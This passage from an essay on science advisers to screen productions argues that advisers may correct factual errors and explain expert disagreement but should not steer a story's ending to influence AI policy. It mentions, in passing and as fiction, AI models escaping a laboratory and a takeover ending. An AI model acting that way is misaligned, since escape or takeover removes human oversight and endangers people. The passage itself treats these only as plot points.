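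A defender of science advice can reply that a story made without an expert still conveys messages. If the writers get their idea of AI from *The Terminator*, an absorbed viewer takes it in as uncritically as they would an expert's. Keeping experts out protects viewers from the experts' biases but not from the writers' mistakes. Advisers also have no veto, so the writers can ignore them.

This reply justifies telling a writer that Anthropic's models didn't escape from a sealed laboratory, but not urging the writer to end the series with a takeover so that voters will demand a pause in AI development, or to cut a frightening scene so that they won't demand one. An adviser who did either would be using the story to win an argument that experts haven't settled. Advisers can avoid this by correcting errors about facts and incidents, explaining where experts disagree, and leaving the ending and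 its moral to the writers.

A production could also publish a web page that names its advisers and their employers and lists which parts of the episode are based on real events and which are invented.
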